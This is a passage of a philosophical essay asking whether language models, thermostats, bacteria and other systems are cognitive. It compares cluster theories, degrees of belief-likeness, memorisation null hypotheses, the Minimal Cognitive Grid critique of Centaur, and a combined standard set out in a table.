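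The evidence about plants is more mixed. A Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, so it must retain some trace of the first touch. In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings learned to associate moving air with light, but Kasey Markel found no evidence of this in a larger experiment in 2020.

Voudouris and colleagues describe much of this research as endorsing the "cognition thesis", that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if they are arranged appropriately. They add that researchers have often deliberately stretched the definition to make it less centred on humans.

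Adams opposes applying the term "cognition" so broadly. He accepts that bacteria and plants process information, but thinks cognition also requires states that have a meaning of their own and can be false. In 2013 he and Rebecca Garrison argued that a cognitive system must do things for reasons that belong to the system as a whole. On that view, something causes a bacterium to swim towards sugar, but the bacterium has no reason to do it. This requirement would put bacteria, slime moulds and plants back on the non-cognitive list. However, Lyon need not accept it, and inflationists and deflationists disagree about whether a chatbot does anything for its own reasons.

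Comparing definitions has not settled the question. In 2019 the journal *Current Biology* asked eleven researchers what cognition is, and their answers differed widely. Barbara Webb, who builds robots modelled on insects, favoured a demanding account. People who build robots often do, perhaps because they know how little machinery it takes to interact skilfully with the world. The answers were short essays, not a poll, so they don't show how many biologists would call a bacterium cognitive. Keijzer has suggested a new word, "cobolism", for the ways organisms use their bodies and surroundings to maintain their metabolism. The term would let biologists study these processes without first agreeing about "cognition".

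Lyon's examples give inflationism little support. If bacteria count as cognitive because they are alive and have to maintain themselves, that is no reason to count language models as cognitive, and rocks and calculators remain non-cognitive. Only someone who doesn't tie cognition to life has to reconsider whether thermostats are non-cognitive.

### Clusters of properties

Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015) offers a replacement for the classical definition. It starts from the tests that comparative psychologists use to decide whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive, including tests for sensitivity to context, the transfer of learning to new situations, and the ability to hold back a habitual response. Many of these properties tend to occur together in behaviour under cognitive control and to be missing from other behaviour.

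The philosopher Richard Boyd had used the same idea to explain natural kinds such as biological species. The members of a species share many features because of common mechanisms, such as inheritance, but a tiger born with three legs is still a tiger. Similarly, Buckner holds that the properties of cognition cluster for a reason that scientists can discover.

Critics object that clusters leave a grey area of systems with some of the properties but not others. This is a problem for a definition meant to identify all and only the cognitive systems. A standard of non-cognition can tolerate a grey area if the agreed cases lie outside it. A rock does, because it has none of Buckner's properties. The calculator is nearly as clear a case, because it doesn't transfer learning or suppress habitual responses.

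A language model has some of the properties in the cluster, such as responding to context and applying a rule from a few examples to new ones. But two things can share many visible properties for different reasons. People long thought jadeite and nephrite were a single stone, jade, before chemists found that they were different minerals. If the properties cluster in people and in language models because of different mechanisms, someone who follows Buckner has to decide how similar the mechanisms must be. A strict standard might exclude chatbots without showing that what they do is less sophisticated.

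### Degrees of belief-likeness

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin proposes that we stop treating belief as something a system either has or lacks. Even human beliefs vary a great deal. A political conviction may last for decades and matter to a person's sense of identity, whereas a belief about where they left their glasses can disappear within minutes without causing distress.

Delusions vary still further. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often fail to ask where the real relative is or who arranged the exchange. The philosopher Andy Egan suggested that such states are halfway between believing and imagining. Shevlin takes up Egan's idea that an attitude can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs to produce conclusions,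 and how much emotion it carries. We could write this as

b = (evidence, inference, emotion)

with a value from 0 to 1 for each. A belief about missing glasses might be (0.9, 0.6, 0.1), and a cherished political belief (0.3, 0.8, 0.9). These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has an agreed way to measure them.

A chatbot's belief-like states might support inference fairly well but involve no emotion. Many of them also disappear when a conversation ends. Shevlin thinks they could still belong to a broader kind that includes human beliefs. He compares this to vision, where the light-sensitive cells of insects and vertebrates respond to light in electrically opposite ways. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision can treat the vertebrate response as essential, while one who studies vision in all animals needs a more general category. He concedes that a search for what human and chatbot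 beliefs have in common might find nothing, or only that it is useful to interpret both as beliefs.

The thermostat is easier to describe if each property of belief comes in degrees. Its state responds well to evidence about one temperature, but it supports no further inferences and carries no emotion. McCarthy could call this state a very minimal belief, and Searle could say it shares one feature with belief. They would agree on the degree to which it has each of the three properties and disagree only about whether to use the word "belief" for it.

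With several dimensions, however, there is often no answer to which of two states is *more* belief-like. The political belief above scores higher than the belief about the glasses on inference and emotion but lower on evidence. To rank them, we have to decide how much each dimension matters, and people who disagree about chatbots may well disagree about that too.

Even if cognition comes in degrees, it may or may not have a sharp boundary. Some philosophers think vague words have exact limits that nobody can know, so that removing one particular hair makes a man bald. Others think there are real borderline cases. Anyone who searches for a mark of the cognitive seems committed to a sharp boundary, but a standard of non-cognition is compatible with either view, just as a man with no hair is bald on both.

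### The lookup table as a null hypothesis

Researchers can also avoid a definition by choosing a default and looking for evidence against it. Millière and Buckner's version of Morgan's canon for language models takes this approach. Its null hypothesis, the claim that an experiment tries to refute, is that the model is retrieving from memory.

Experimenters have trained neural networks on millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, which left no general principle to learn, and the networks memorised the labels anyway. A high score on a test that was in the training data is therefore weak evidence of anything more than memory.

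The useful experiments control the model's training data. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects are next to their verbs. These models could still choose the right verb form when many words separated the verb from its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". A store of phrases from the training text would have had no entry for such sentences.

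Results were less favourable in other experiments, where standard language models put familiar words into familiar structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely on structures more deeply nested than any in training. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test, and the models improved considerably once researchers removed those features. So the null hypothesis may be refuted for one capacity and remain plausible for another.

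The null hypothesis is false of calculators too, so it doesn't provide a standard for non-cognition. A deflationist can therefore reject it for a language model without changing their position.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

A default is useful only if evidence could overturn it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, argues that some denials of machine intelligence fail this requirement. Someone in the trap assumes that a certain kind of thing can't have a capacity, sees it do what would count as evidence of the capacity in anything else, and reclassifies the evidence as imitation. Gilestro finds the same pattern in reactions to research on animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their own turn, they chose a nearer ball than the one they had seen moved, so they weren't simply copying.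 Sceptics still tended to assume that some simple rule must explain such results.

Gilestro offers seven tests for the trap, including whether the sceptic's criteria have shifted once machines met them and whether the same standard would apply to people. The tests lead to one question for the sceptic: at what point in the continued improvement of language models would you concede that this is no longer mimicry? An acceptable answer has to meet three constraints:

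1. It describes a test that someone could run.
2. Meeting it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
3. The sceptic commits to it before the results arrive.

The demand is reasonable, and some deflationists can meet it. Block might accept that his machine is intelligent if he found that it had no lookup table, but not because it conversed better. Bennett could say that he would reconsider his denial that a system has a belief if no single mechanism turned out to explain its behaviour. Searle is in a weaker position because he requires causal powers equal to a brain's but gives no test for finding them in a machine.

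Some of the diagnostic tests need careful use. Gilestro treats it as enough to diagnose the trap if the sceptic's conclusion follows from what the entity *is*. But the argument that a device with too few states can't remember which of eight doors it came through also relies on what the device is, and it is sound because someone can check the number of states. Inflationists should also have to answer the reverse question of which results would make them withdraw a belief they had attributed to a chatbot.

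### A grid for cognitive plausibility

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) do commit to a quantitative procedure in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, their critique of Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices that people made in psychological experiments. Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, partly because it predicts people's choices well. The critics reply that matching people's behaviour isn't evidence that a model produces it in the same way.

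They use the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto introduced in 2021. The grid scores how far a system's workings follow a theory of how people perform a task, how many kinds of task it covers, and how closely its accuracy, errors and speed match people's. For the first of these, each requirement i of the theory has a weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 if the system implements it and 0 if not:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

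ratio = (1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

A ratio above 1 means that the system departs from the theory more than it follows it.

The task was a game in which a player chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually goes to a particular planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The player then chooses between two aliens, either of which may have treasure. According to the theory, people update their estimates after each reward, combine the chance of reaching each planet with what it is worth, and hold the relevant information in a memory limited to a few items. Centaur scored only for holding the information, which had a weight of 1/6, so its ratio is about 4.7. For range, it received full marks for language, reasoning and quantities but none for vision or movement, which gives 0.375 out of 1.

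This is good evidence against Centaur as a theory of how people play the game, but much weaker evidence that Centaur is non-cognitive, because the grid measures likeness to humans. Centaur lost a mark because its memory was too large, and an octopus that solved the problem in its own way would also lose marks.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave other language models a description of how the game's rewards worked, and found that these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had to estimate these models' probabilities by repeated sampling. They present such results as showing that non-cognitive systems can produce the same behaviour. But these models are also language models, so an inflationist would not accept them as examples of non-cognitive systems.

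### A combined standard

The prototype and cluster theories both suggest a standard that requires several properties to be missing at once. Three of the earlier criteria can be combined in this way:

if x is simple, inflexible and without internal representations, then x does not have C.

This standard implies that every cognitive system has at least one of three properties, namely complexity, flexibility or internal representations. That is easier to accept than a requirement that every cognitive system have a particular one of them. For example, van Gelder can deny that cognition needs representations and still accept this standard. The standard also comes with an explanation, since it is hard to see how a system with none of these properties could remember, plan or infer anything.

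In the table, "simple" means a short account covers how the system works and everything it does, and "inflexible" means it can't take on a new kind of task. A "yes" counts towards being non-cognitive. The last column combines only the three columns before it, because causation and mechanism apply to people as much as to thermostats.

| System | Causes alone | Mechanism | Simple | Inflexible | No representations | Last three together |
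|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Digger wasp | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No | No, for recent ones | Disputed | No |
| Human | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Whether the thermostat meets the combined standard depends entirely on whether its metal strip represents the temperature. Like the thermostat, the calculator is simple and inflexible, but it clearly meets the standard only if representations must have non-derived content. The lookup table is disputed on all three criteria, for the same reasons it was a difficult case for each one separately.

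Experiments with probes and interventions could help with the disputed cell for language models. Millière and Buckner suggest that if a model's inner state registers a singular subject as plural and the model gets the verb wrong, researchers could correct the state and see whether the model then gets the verb right.

Even a negative result would leave the last column unchanged, because a system must have all three properties to meet the standard. A deflationist could call language models simple because their first training objective was simple, but would still have to show that recent ones are inflexible. The combined standard therefore gives no reason to call a language model non-cognitive, though failing to meet it doesn't make the model cognitive. The standard may be more useful for ELIZA, a short program that was confined to one kind of conversation and, on most accounts, didn't represent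 what people told it. An inflationist could use the standard to exclude ELIZA without relying on any claim about ChatGPT.

A looser version would require only two of the three properties. Thermostats and calculators would then count as non-cognitive because they are simple and inflexible, whether or not they represent anything. The wasp, the human and the recent language models would not, since each has at most one. This version fits the agreed examples better, but it is harder to justify because it implies that a simple, inflexible device with representations could not have even a little cognition. McCarthy denied this about the thermostat.
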